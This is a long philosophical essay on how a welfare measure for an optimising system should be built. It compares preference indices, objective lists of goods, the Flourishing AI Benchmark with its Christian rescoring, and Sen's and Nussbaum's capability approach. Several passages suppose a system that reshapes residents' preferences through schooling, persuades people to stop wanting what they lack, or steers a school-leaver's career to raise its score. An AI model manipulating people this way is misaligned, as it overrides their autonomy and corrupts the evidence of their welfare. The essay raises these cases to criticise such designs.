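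| Aspect of one's own life | Rank in one group | Rank in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of purpose | 9 (attend services at least monthly) | 72 (attend less often) |
| Life satisfaction | 36 (attend services at least monthly) | 9 (attend less often) |
| Life satisfaction | 5 (income above $50,000) | 41 (income below $50,000) |

A system that measures welfare by life satisfaction would match the stated preferences of richer and less religious Americans more closely than those of poorer and more religious ones. In questions about votes on national policy, liberals ranked the condition of animals and the environment first, while conservatives ranked it 113th.

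Benjamin and colleagues admit that hypothetical choices are an imperfect guide to real ones. People may have played down status because they don't like to admit wanting it. The researchers don't see this as entirely a flaw, since the preferences people would like to have may be a better guide to welfare than the ones they act on. Someone who would like to care less about status will probably agree, but this is another correction to people's actual preferences, made this time by the respondents themselves.

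In the later *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people about their actual lives. Respondents rated their present level of different aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or five of another. The first version drew on over a million choices by 3,358 people. A point of an aspect to do with family, money or health was typically worth 5 to 20 times as much to them as a point of the average aspect, while a point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much. Family, money and health again came first in a revised version with 896 people and over half a million choices. In both versions, individuals differed widely, but mostly within demographic groups rather than between them. Giving all religious people one set of weights and everyone else another would therefore not account for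 most of the disagreement.

The obvious remedy is to give each person their own weights. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Constructing a Survey-Based Well-Being Index*, ask how to build an index in a "politically neutral way" and set out a personal one:

$$\text{PWB} = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial u(w)}{\partial w_j}\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is a person's level of aspect $j$, and the fraction is how much that person would value a little more of it, relative to the other aspects. The measure therefore gives the monk's silence as much weight as the monk does.

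This comes closer to neutrality than any of the measures so far, but it has limits. Somebody still has to choose the aspects, which should cover everything that matters to people without counting anything twice, and the researchers' list of candidates had grown to more than 2,000. The index also tracks one person at a time, so adding the monk's score to the entrepreneur's raises the old problem of comparing welfare between people. And the weights are accurate only for small changes. A monk with eight hours of silence a day might give up one of them for a warmer cell, but he wouldn't necessarily give up all eight for a heated house. A strong optimiser is likely to make much larger changes than people had in mind when they answered.

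### When the system can change what people want

The best defence of subjective measures is that they are less partisan than any list of goods. A contented hermit scores lower on a list that includes friendship, while a preference index gives friendship whatever weight he gives it. Benjamin and colleagues make this case, preferring to rely on what people say they care about rather than "paternalistically" on experts. None of the objections above shows that experts would do better. For a decision like next year's building grant, a survey of the residents' own trade-offs is probably the fairest measure available, provided they know roughly what they are choosing between.

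The defence depends on the residents' preferences being independent of the system. Suppose 30% of residents want the monastery to stay. The system runs the school and advises people on careers, and after twenty years only 5% want it to stay. A preference measure would then count closing the monastery as giving people what they want. Even if the system had no incentive to change anyone's preferences, the later preferences would be poor evidence that closure is good for the valley, because the system helped to form them.

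The council could keep using the preferences people had at the start, but then it would judge children by their grandparents' wishes. It could instead ignore preferences that come from manipulation. Li's research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) reports the related worry that AI systems aligned to bare preferences may adopt norms that arose from manipulation, addiction and imbalances of power. To exclude manipulated preferences, the designers need a definition of manipulation. They could base it on honesty and respect without deciding whether prayer is better than business, so it needn't bring back a conception of the good. But they would still be choosing a standard that the residents may dispute.

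The designers also can't look for what people wanted before anyone influenced them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. They conclude that preferences are a poor target for AI systems with a broad remit, and propose aligning such systems with norms suited to their social roles instead. A child in the valley has no settled view about monasteries until somebody teaches her about them. If the system teaches her, her later opinion can't show that it taught her well.

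An objective measure has an advantage here. A system can raise life satisfaction by teaching people to expect less, but persuasion cannot raise life expectancy if people keep dying young. The widows near Calcutta would have scored well on a survey of how healthy they felt, but a doctor who examined them might have found that many were ill.

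## Objective lists of goods and the charge of elitism

Objective-list theorists judge whole lives by an objective standard, as a doctor who examined the widows near Calcutta would judge their health. Most people accept such a standard for health, but fewer accept one for friendship, knowledge or religion, and critics call the theory elitist.

### What goes on the list

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, suggests that knowledge, moral goodness, rational activity, raising children well, developing one's abilities and appreciating real beauty might all be on such a list as good things. Losing one's liberty, being deceived, and taking aesthetic pleasure in something ugly might be on it as bad things. On this list, a man who enjoys the look of the plastic gnomes in his garden would be slightly worse off for enjoying it if the gnomes are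 in fact ugly.

According to Parfit, a desire theorist thinks being deceived is bad for you because you don't want to be, whereas an objective list theorist thinks its badness is the reason you don't want it. The monk would side with the list theorist. He prays because he thinks God deserves worship, and if he stopped wanting to pray, he would think he had lost something important. A preference measure can give prayer exactly the weight he gives it and still misrepresent why he values it, since it counts prayer as good for him only because he wants it.

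Objective list theorists disagree about which goods belong on the list. The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods, which *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) sets out. Fletcher (2013) proposes six in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*. The table sorts both lists by theme.

| Theme | Finnis | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Sociability, including friendship | Friendship |
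| Character | Practical reasonableness | Virtue, self-respect |
| Activity | Play | Achievement |
| Understanding and beauty | Knowledge, aesthetic experience | None |
| Feelings | None | Happiness, pleasure |
| The body | Life | None |
| The divine | Religion | None |

Friendship is the only good that clearly appears on both Finnis's and Fletcher's lists. Finnis deliberately leaves out pleasure because he thinks that nobody sensible would plug into Nozick's experience machine, and that a good can be worth having even when it brings no satisfaction. An hour of prayer, for example, may be good for a monk who gets no satisfaction from it. Fletcher doesn't explain why he leaves out religion, but he does say how one could justify leaving out knowledge. When knowledge seems good for someone, that person has usually reached a goal or exercised a virtue, so listing knowledge separately would count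 the same good twice.

A system that used Finnis's list would credit the monk directly for what he cares about most, while one that used Fletcher's would credit his prayer only if, for example, it made him happier or more virtuous, or counted as an achievement. Both are objective lists by philosophers who have thought hard about the subject.

### The charge of elitism

The philosopher Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the common objection that objective list theories are elitist because they seem to call things good for people "even if those people will not enjoy them" and do not want them.

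1. An objective-list theory counts certain things as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.
2. Some people neither want nor enjoy some of those things.
3. The theory therefore marks down those people's lives by a standard they don't share.
4. A good theory of well-being would not mark down anyone's life by a standard that person doesn't share.

If all four claims are true, no objective-list theory is a good theory of well-being. The complaint is about ranking lives, not about list theorists thinking themselves better judges or wanting to give more to people who live well.

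The objection also applies to some theories that people usually consider subjective. Fletcher describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul or anger his God. A hedonist must hold that any pleasure the ascetic feels is still good for him. Partly for this reason, Fletcher classes hedonism as a list theory with one entry. So a council that rejected lists as elitist and told its system to maximise pleasure instead would still face the objection. Only a theory that makes a person's good depend on that person's own attitudes could escape it, and those theories have the problems with mistaken, adaptive and manipulated preferences described in the previous section.

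### Elitist and true

Crisp mentions the option of accepting the charge, since a theory could be both elitist and true. Support for this usually comes from odd cases. Parfit borrows from Rawls a man who knows all the facts and would still rather count blades of grass than make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics. *The Elements of Well-Being* includes examples of people who want a saucer of mud for its own sake, or want to turn on as many radios as possible. Some philosophers think that if the grass-counter really is informed and has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for him. Most people probably think his life could go better, which means judging him by a standard he doesn't share. They have therefore given up the fourth premise, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't.

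This reply is of limited use to the designers of a welfare measure. The grass-counter example is convincing because there is so little to be said for counting grass. We can see that mathematics is worth more without working out how much of one would make up for the loss of the other. But the monk and the entrepreneur each have a great deal of something valuable, and the system can rank them only if its measure specifies how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

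The methods philosophers use to build lists of goods don't establish how important each good is relative to the others. Fletcher suggests imagining two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then giving one of them a candidate for the list, such as autonomy. If that person now seems better off, the candidate probably belongs there. To check whether an existing entry is a mistake, we imagine two people who differ only in how much of it they have, and ask whether they seem equally well off. Because each test holds everything else fixed, it can show that friendship counts, but not how many friends make up for an abandoned career. Fletcher says that his theory doesn't specify the relative importance of the six goods.

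Finnis goes further and denies that his seven goods have any objective order of importance. Each can reasonably seem the most important when we concentrate on it. Life matters most to someone who is drowning, while a scholar may arrange decades around knowledge. If the scholar then gives up her career to nurse a sick husband, her priorities have changed, but on Finnis's view the value of knowledge hasn't. If he is right, there is no true weight for a designer to estimate when giving religion a weight of 0.1.

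That may be too pessimistic. Crisp points out that we weigh the parts of our own well-being against one another all the time, as when someone considers a well-paid job hundreds of miles from friends and family. Some people make such choices badly, but one person may take the job and another turn it down without either being wrong. A fixed measure would have to apply the same weights to both people. So even if the list is true, that doesn't make the weights true, and the system's decision about the building grant depends on them.

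### Goods that count only for people who care about them

A gentler reply is to change the theory so that nothing benefits people who are indifferent to it. Parfit ends his appendix with a view of this kind. Hedonists often argue that knowledge wouldn't be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it, and conclude that the pleasure is what matters. Parfit replies that this doesn't follow, because the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, or mutual love, while strongly wanting it, and neither the having nor the wanting is worth much alone.

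Philosophers call such views hybrid. Dworkin defended a similar principle, the endorsement constraint, according to which nothing adds to the value of a person's life unless that person endorses it. If a misanthrope's family adores him but he thinks their love is worthless, it adds little to the value of his life.

Fletcher gets a similar result in a different way. He chose six goods that each involve a favourable attitude. You can't be friends with someone you feel nothing for, and you can't achieve something you never aimed at. He does this partly to satisfy Peter Railton, who thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that a person's good might leave that person completely unmoved. On Fletcher's view, the council couldn't improve a hermit's life by sending neighbours to supper if he merely put up with them. But a hermit with no friends and no wish for any still lacks one of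 the six goods, so a measure built on Fletcher's list would normally give him a lower score.

An optimiser makes a further difficulty visible. Suppose that designers turn the hybrid view into a score by multiplying how much of each good a person has by how much the person cares about it:

$$S = \sum_j w_j\, g_j\, a_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight on good $j$, $g_j$ is how much of it the person has, and $a_j$ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't care about it to 1 for someone who cares fully. Suppose there are two goods, prayer and company, with equal weights. The hermit scores 0.9 for prayer, which he cares about fully. Neighbours drop in now and then, so he scores 0.3 for company, which he doesn't care about at all. His total is 0.45. Sending more neighbours adds nothing, as the hybrid view implies, so the system has no reason to force company on him. But persuading him to care fully about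 the visits he already gets would raise his total to 0.60, which gives the system a good reason to try.

The designers might try to fix this by scoring people only on the goods they care about. The hermit then scores 0.9, and the system leaves him alone. But a sociable monk who has the same amounts of prayer and company, and cares about both, scores 0.6. He would score 0.9 if the system persuaded him that company doesn't matter. The revised formula therefore rewards the system for making people stop wanting what they lack, whereas the original rewarded it for making them want more of what they have. Persuading a lonely man to stop hoping for friends is probably easier than finding him some.

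Dworkin would not count endorsement produced by manipulation, and designers could exclude it too. They would then need a definition of manipulation, as designers of preference measures do. The formula also still includes the weight $w_j$. A monk who cares about both prayer and company may disagree with the designers about which matters more, and the hybrid view doesn't settle whose weighting to use.

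### Many good lives

Raz is a perfectionist, but he thinks that many incompatible ways of life are valuable and that no single one is best. A person can't be both a good monk and a good father of six, but it would be strange to say that everyone who chose one of these lives had made a mistake. An objective list theory is much less offensive if its list is long enough to include what is valuable in both lives. It could then count both the monk and the entrepreneur as living well, though perhaps not someone who spends their life counting blades of grass.

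James Griffin proposed a list with some of this flexibility, although he rejected objective-list theory because he thought it ignored differences between people. He held that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies informed desires, and that any properly informed person would want five things. Skelton's *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )* lists these as accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations, and what Griffin called "the components of human existence", which include autonomy and liberty. The right balance among them depends on each person's desires, capacities and skills. Autonomy might make someone so anxious that they would be better off without it, even though it is still valuable to them.

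This is probably the best a list can do for the monk, because each person gets their own set of weights. But Griffin didn't let people change what was on the list. He thought that somebody unmoved by accomplishment lacked understanding, and that a life with only one or two of the goods, in whatever amount, would not be the best life. Many monks lead roughly that kind of life. Skelton finds it arbitrary to let a person's nature decide the balance of goods but not which goods belong on the list. Griffin could answer that a list anyone could edit would become a record of preferences. That seems right, but it means the monk can adjust his weights only within limits Griffin has set.

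A longer list also gives designers more to decide, since six goods need five relative weights and twenty need nineteen. Any set of weights will also rank lives that Raz thinks have no ranking. His test for such cases is whether a small improvement to one life makes it better than the other. Suppose that neither the monk's life nor the entrepreneur's is better, and that the entrepreneur then gets one extra free afternoon a month, which improves her life a little. If the two lives had been exactly equal, hers would now be better than the monk's. Most people don't think that an afternoon could make hers the better life, which suggests that the two were never equal and can't be ranked against each other. But if both lives score 0.50 and the afternoon adds 0.01, the system must put the entrepreneur ahead.

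Designers could avoid ranking good lives by using a threshold. Fletcher mentions that someone who accepted his list might hold that a sufficient amount of any one good is enough for a good life. A system built on that idea would count the people above the threshold and ignore differences among them. The monk would qualify through virtue and the entrepreneur through achievement, so converting either would not raise the count. This answers much of the objection but has drawbacks. The system would do nothing to turn a tolerable life into a splendid one, and it would lift people over the threshold with whichever good was easiest to provide, regardless of what they had hoped to do. Someone would also have to decide how much of a good such as virtue is enough.

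### Believing in a good without promoting it

Crisp's last point is that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a very elitist one and still oppose all interference with people's lives for their own good. On some readings, Mill came close to this. Fletcher makes the same point in a footnote, saying that if something would be good for you, it obviously doesn't follow that other people may foist it on you. This reply works for a philosopher who only believes that friendship is good for people, but not for designers who have told a system to maximise it.

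Some list theorists answer the worry about interference by putting autonomy on the list. But this lets the system trade autonomy for other goods. Suppose that autonomy has a weight of 0.3 and financial security a weight of 0.2, and that steering a school-leaver into accountancy lowers her autonomy by 0.2 and raises her financial security by 0.4. The loss of autonomy lowers her score by 0.06 and the gain in security raises it by 0.08, so the system steers her. Mill's kind of liberal would instead treat her freedom as a limit on what anyone may do to her, however large the gain.

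### One list and two standards

Developers of AI tests already use lists like these. The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores models' answers on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, took most of the list from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. In 2017 VanderWeele proposed five domains, chosen because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability to one version of his measure because it helps people keep the other goods.

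VanderWeele regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a seventh dimension, partly because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. That finding would support treating faith as a cause of flourishing rather than a component. Their better reason is that, for many religious people, communion with God is a large part of what flourishing means. It isn't for many other people, so it is harder to argue that nearly everyone wants the seventh dimension than the first five.

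The best-known research on these domains is the Global Flourishing Study, which is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Hilliard and colleagues report that, on average across countries, people rated their lives and happiness highest if they were older, married, retired or better educated, or if they attended religious services more than once a week. A study this large can show a lot about who is doing well, but it is less useful for setting weights, because a high score for meaning doesn't show how much comfort someone would give up for it. The study also doesn't show that a monk in one country and an entrepreneur in another want the same thing when both want a meaningful life.

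The original benchmark tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had fixed answers, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest were requests for advice, such as how to find one's way again after feeling spiritually lost. Language models acting as experts in each dimension judged the advice. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100. The average score was 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

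The judges scored each answer using 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. About 12 of the roughly 30 points depend on whether the answer refers to the dimension's principles and agrees with most of them. An answer earns another point for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with the dimension, and one for acknowledging diverse values, so the rubric doesn't simply reward preaching. But a model can still gain points by urging someone towards faith, which moves from believing in a good to promoting it.

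Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, then applied a different standard to the same list. They cut the benchmark to 807 questions and scored 20 models on it by general criteria and by Christian ones. The dimensions, questions and scoring structure stayed the same, but the judges' roles and the definitions they used for the open-ended part changed. The average overall score was 78 by the general criteria and 61 by the Christian ones.

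| Dimension | Points lost | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |

The order of the models changed too. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first on the general criteria with 85, but fell to joint eighth on the Christian criteria with 63. Qwen3 235B rose from joint sixth, with 83, to first, with 70. A developer choosing the top model would therefore have chosen a different one under each standard, even though both used the same list.

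Skytland and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer recommends forgiveness as a way to heal, and suggests keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. The answer that Christian judges prefer cites the letter to the Ephesians, presents forgiveness as a reflection of God's grace, and suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor. Both answers recommend forgiving and say that it needn't mean reconciliation. In another example, a successful person feels empty. One answer tells them to work out what matters to them, and the other to discern what God is calling them to do. The answers differ on what a purpose is, although both would come under "meaning" on any list.

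This is strong evidence that people can agree on a list and still disagree about what its entries mean. Disagreement is greatest where the entry's name leaves most to interpretation. Health lost only 5 points, presumably because Christians and secular doctors want much the same from a course of treatment. Almost everyone wants meaning and happiness, as a defender of a list might point out, but a judge needs a more specific account of both to mark an answer.

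Skytland and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the models default to what they call procedural secularism, which avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy first and relies on the language of therapy. They describe its repeated effect on users as "digital catechesis", or religious instruction by machine. If they are right, an assistant that nobody designed to favour a secular life could still favour one in effect, by making a religious life harder to keep up.

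The 17-point fall can't establish this by itself. More specific criteria are usually harder to meet, so some of the fall may be due to the criteria being specific rather than Christian. To separate the two, someone could write equally detailed criteria for Buddhists, Muslims and secular humanists, and judge the same answers by each. If scores fell by about 17 points every time, the answers would look less secularist and more like attempts to avoid offending anyone. Skytland and colleagues suggest benchmarks for other traditions as future work. The models also didn't know whom they were advising. Skytland and colleagues note that models can write in a Christian voice when asked, but have not yet tested how much of the gap a simple instruction to do so would close.

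Both versions score the advice a model gives, but neither tracks whether that advice helps people like the one with the unforgiven friend. The judges are also language models, and a model playing a Christian expert may mark answers differently from a pastor. Skytland and colleagues checked a sample with two judges and found that the ranking of models held up, but both judges were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they may make the same mistakes. Human experts reviewed the questions, but theologians and pastors have yet to mark the answers.

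The scores also depend on how the test is built. The average for faith was 35 in the original benchmark and 79 on the general criteria in the revised one, after changes to both the questions and the models. Comparing the Christian score of 48 with the original 35 would wrongly suggest that the models do better by Christian standards than by general ones.

The lead researchers on the Christian version work for Gloo, a company that sells AI products to churches and other religious organisations. Gloo stands to gain if general-purpose models seem to serve Christians badly. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the main finding is hardly surprising, but outsiders can't easily check the marking because the full set of questions and the models' answers are not public.

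Even Christians disagree a good deal among themselves. Skytland and colleagues base their criteria on the Nicene Creed, which Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share, and keep disputes about the sacraments out of the questions. Yet they fault the models for avoiding "sacramental or covenantal language" about relationships, which some Protestants would avoid as well. A narrower standard would fit some Christians better and others worse.

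For private advice, this may not matter much. An assistant could use a Christian standard for the monk and a secular one for the entrepreneur, and each could correct it when it misunderstood them. But the council can't divide the valley's school this way. If religious and secular families both send their children there, the system has to decide what to teach in lessons on living a meaningful life.

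## Capabilities in place of welfare: Sen, Nussbaum and Rawls

The school could make sure that every child can later live by either view of a meaningful life, and try to teach neither. A girl who can read, earn a living and travel to a convent could become a nun or an accountant, and the school needn't prefer one to the other. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this idea into the capability approach. They judge how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, and let them choose among these.

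### Fasting and starving

A monk who eats one small meal a day during Lent may be as hungry as a labourer who eats the same because he can't afford more. A measure of functionings, which records what people actually do or are, gives both the same low score for nourishment. But the monk could choose to eat more. Fasting, in Sen's words, is "choosing to starve when one does have other options" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*). A measure of capabilities includes those other options, so the monk scores well on it and the labourer badly.

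To tell the two men apart with a capability measure, the council only has to find out what each could do today, whereas with a satisfaction measure it would have to ask how each came to want so little.

A single parent with few skills may be able to take a job with long hours or look after her children at home, but not both. Listing each option separately would wrongly imply that she could combine them. Sen therefore looks at the combinations of functionings that a person can achieve together, and calls the set of all these combinations the person's capability set.

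### What people get from the same resources

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as another man does. A government that maximises total utility would give the disabled man less money, because the other man gets more utility from it. With the logarithmic returns used earlier for the two communities, he would get a third of the total. His disability and his smaller income would both leave him worse off. A government that equalises utility would give him more than the other man. Rawls's difference principle compares people's shares of primary goods, so his disability would not change how much he gets.

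Sen then supposes that the man is as happy as everyone else, perhaps because he has a sunny temperament or expects a reward in heaven. A government that equalises utility no longer has any reason to help him. He is neither unhappy nor short of goods, so if we still think he has a claim to help, Sen thinks it is because he can't move about.

| Standard | Disabled and unhappy | Disabled and cheerful |
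|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | Less than an equal share | Less than an equal share |
| Equalise utility | More | Nothing extra |
| Rawls's difference principle | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Equalise basic capabilities | More | More |

Sen accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism about goods, because he thinks Rawls treats income as an advantage in itself, when the advantage lies in what a particular person can do with it. A woman can use a bicycle to get to work if she has learned to ride, if local custom allows women to cycle, and if there is a road. Sen's followers call these personal, social and environmental conversion factors.

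We can write the idea down by letting $m$ be a person's income and $c_i(b)$ be what it would cost person $i$ to live the life $b$. The person's capability set is then

$$Q_i(m) = \{\, b : c_i(b) \le m \,\}$$

Rawls's measure of income compares $m$ between people, whereas Sen wants to compare their capabilities, $Q_i$. Lowry, in *Sen's Capability Critique*, gives the example of a basketball league that charges 60 dollars to join and plays in a building without wheelchair access. Most people in town can join by paying the fee, but a wheelchair user can't join at any price. Giving them another 60 dollars wouldn't change this, but a ramp, a wheelchair league or a set of sports chairs for anyone to borrow might, as might medical treatment, if any exists.

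### Whether ranking capabilities takes a comprehensive doctrine

Rawls replied that a government could not use this standard without taking sides about the good life. His worry amounts to the following argument.

1. To say which of two people has more capability, a government must rank the lives open to each of them.
2. It can rank those lives only by adopting one comprehensive doctrine.
3. It may not settle citizens' claims by a doctrine that some reasonable citizens reject.

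If all this is true, a government has to compare citizens by something more modest than their capabilities, such as primary goods.

Sen replied in "Justice: Means versus Freedoms" (1990) that the ranking does not require a single doctrine. Capability is a freedom to choose among different lives, so someone can value it without favouring any one of them. He agreed with Rawls that nobody can claim extra money for having expensive ends, but added that people also differ in how much the same resources help them achieve their ends, whatever those are. A disabled person may get less from an equal share than other people do, no matter which doctrine she holds.

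It seems right that some capability sets can be compared without weights. If two women have the same income but only one can climb stairs, she can do everything the other can do, and she can also reach the chapel gallery and the bank on the first floor. A monk and an entrepreneur will disagree about whether the gallery or the bank matters more, but they will agree that she has more freedom, because her capability set contains the other woman's.

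In most pairs, neither set contains the other. For example, one woman might live beside the monastery, where there are no jobs, and another beside the business park, where there is nowhere to worship. Sen rejects ranking sets by counting their options, because a few options a person values can give her more freedom than many she finds worthless. So somebody has to decide how much each option is worth, and the monk and the entrepreneur disagree again. A vote could set the weights without relying on a comprehensive doctrine, but the monks might lose and then live under weights they reject. Rawls's claim about ranking, though false for the first pair, is therefore close to true for the second.

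Sen recognised part of this problem in 1979. He called the indexing of capabilities a serious difficulty, and said that where people's preferences differ, a society has to fall back on "established conventions of relative importance". He expected the weights to depend on culture. In a valley where most people work at the business park, the conventions would presumably suit those workers better than they would suit the monks.

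Rawls never denied that people convert resources differently, but he thought the standard could stay the same. He framed his principles for citizens whose physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and thought that hard cases could distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that avoiding hard cases for fear of making a mistake may lead to the opposite mistake. He added that the problem isn't confined to a few hard cases, because people also differ in climate, body size, working conditions and much else.

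In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls later agreed with Sen that basic capabilities are of the first importance, and *Reasoning About Development* (Wells 2013) notes that he adapted his account of primary goods somewhat in response to the criticism. But he still assumed that every citizen has enough capability to take part in social cooperation. He left illness and accidents to legislators, who would know how common each condition is and what treatment costs, and could aim to return people to normal working and civic life. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Measuring Justice*, a collection on the dispute, suggests that the two approaches need each other, since it is hard to discuss people's ends without discussing their means.

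Lowry argues that the remaining disagreement between Rawls and the capability approach is confined to social and personal life. To check whether poor citizens have a fair chance of political influence, a government following Rawls has to look at who votes and who holds office. To check whether they have fair opportunities at work, it has to look at who graduates and who gets the good jobs. These are in effect lists of valuable functionings. For social and personal life, Rawls uses income as a stand-in, because judging success there would mean judging what makes life worth living. On Lowry's reading, Rawls can value a café as somewhere to work or to organise a campaign, but not as somewhere to enjoy an afternoon.

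Rawls chose his standard to avoid judging prayer. But if Lowry is right, that standard gives the government no reason to build a ramp for an old monk who can no longer climb the steps to the chapel. The monk keeps his legal right to worship there and his share of income, and he doesn't need the chapel to work or vote.

### Nussbaum's ten thresholds

Nussbaum is more willing than Sen to say which capabilities matter. Her list has ten:

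- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes forming and reflecting on one's own conception of the good
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes political participation and holding property.

Several of these also appear on Finnis's list of things that are good for people to have, his basic goods, but Nussbaum requires only that people be able to have them if they want to. She points out that someone with normal opportunities for sex can choose celibacy, and someone with opportunities for play can choose to work all the time. The monk and the entrepreneur could each meet her standard while neglecting half the list.

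She also doesn't add the capabilities up. Each has a threshold, and justice requires a government to bring every citizen up to every threshold. If $k_{ij}$ is how much of capability $j$ person $i$ has, and $t_j$ is the threshold, the requirement is

$$k_{ij} \ge t_j \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every capability } j$$

This rule doesn't weight capabilities against each other, so a government can't make up for a shortfall in one with a surplus in another. The system described earlier steered a school-leaver into accountancy because her gain in financial security outweighed her loss of autonomy. If that loss took her below the threshold for practical reason, Nussbaum would call it an injustice, even if she became rich.

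Sometimes a government can't reach every threshold at once. Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, admits that no nation fully meets her list, and says that anyone left below a threshold suffers an injustice, which is worse than an ordinary loss. She hopes governments will look for ways to resolve the conflict instead of choosing a capability to give up. For example, some poor families in India were sending their children to work instead of to school. The state of Tamil Nadu began serving a midday meal at school, which gave parents a reason to send them, and in 2001 the Supreme Court started ordering schools across the country to do the same, with minimum amounts of calories and protein. That was a good solution, but Nussbaum doesn't weight the capabilities, so her approach gives little help to a finance minister who can afford only clinics or schools this year.

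Nussbaum offers the list as a political agreement among people who hold different religious and secular doctrines, and as a template for constitutions. She does not use it to judge which lives are best or to settle what justice requires above the thresholds. Each nation sets its own thresholds and fills in the details. One nation may pay for both Western and Ayurvedic medicine, for example, and another only for Western medicine.

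Nussbaum has also changed her mind about how far nations may differ. She used to think Germany's history justified its ban on antisemitic publications. After campaigns in India against books about Hinduism, she decided that people would abuse any exception based on a country's history, and she now defends a high and nearly uniform threshold for free speech. Her change of mind shows how much can depend on one person's judgement about where a threshold belongs, though she would leave the decision itself to each nation's democratic process.

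Latkovskis (2021), in *Comprehensive Anti-Perfectionist Capability Approach to Justice*, thinks Nussbaum's position is inconsistent because she needs a robust account of a dignified human life to generate ten entitlements, but also wants the state to be strictly neutral between reasonable doctrines. Nussbaum can answer that people may share the idea of dignity for political purposes and ground it in different ways, the monk in the image of God and the entrepreneur in something else. This answer is convincing for bodily integrity, which almost any reasonable doctrine gives people a reason to protect, but less convincing for play or relations with other species. The monk may think a life can have its full dignity without the chance of either. He might still vote to give people that chance, but because it is pleasant, not because justice requires it.

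### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Sen won't endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion. He doesn't object to lists as such, since he uses particular ones in his own research on poverty. In his 2005 essay *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he considers whether we need a complete list before we can use capabilities to make sense of human rights. His answer relies on public reasoning, in which people state their claims, hear objections and sometimes change their minds. The right list for a famine may be very short, and a rich country arguing about its schools will need a different one.

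This gives the monks a hearing that a philosopher's list might not, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. Lowry points out that a capability theorist can recognise a disadvantage only if the lost functioning is on the public list. If the valley leaves silence off the list, losing silence will not count as a loss of capability. A longer list would help, but it would also give people more to disagree about. Sen has never explained in detail how the public discussion should work, so it is hard to say how well a minority of thirty monks would do in it.

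Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen can't avoid perfectionism even by leaving the list of capabilities open. Sen counts capabilities to do what people have reason to value, and he expects their values to survive reflective scrutiny. This disadvantages someone who holds a belief because her grandmother held it and who sees no point in examining it. Sen could reply that he only asks people to give reasons when they want others to pay for something. That demand is reasonable in decisions about public spending, but it would be less reasonable if officials also used it to decide which parts of the grandmother's way of life count as valuable.

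### Hard cases

The monk's vows are harder to classify than his fast, which he could stop at any time. At twenty-two, he gave his inheritance to the order and promised to obey the abbot. At sixty, he has no savings and no trade, and has never rented a room. He chose all this, but he now has fewer options than the labourer's children. If we look only at his present capability set, he is badly off.

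In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) defends Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who accused him of an "athletic" picture of life in which people flourish only by constantly choosing and striving. In Pettit's view, people can be free without making the choices themselves, as long as what happens depends on what they prefer. Doctors respect an unconscious patient's freedom when they withhold a treatment because she would have refused it. An abbot can decide when a monk sleeps, works and eats without making him unfree, if the arrangement would change once the monk stopped accepting it.

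Pettit sets two conditions for the monk's freedom. The monk must get his way whichever option he prefers, because otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. He also must not depend on anyone's goodwill, so it isn't enough that a kindly abbot would probably let him go. A government could meet both conditions without changing the order's rule, by enforcing his right to leave and guaranteeing a basic pension to anyone who does. Nussbaum could ask for much the same under her capability of control over one's environment. Some abbots may feel that a pension for leavers weakens the vow, but most monks could probably accept it.

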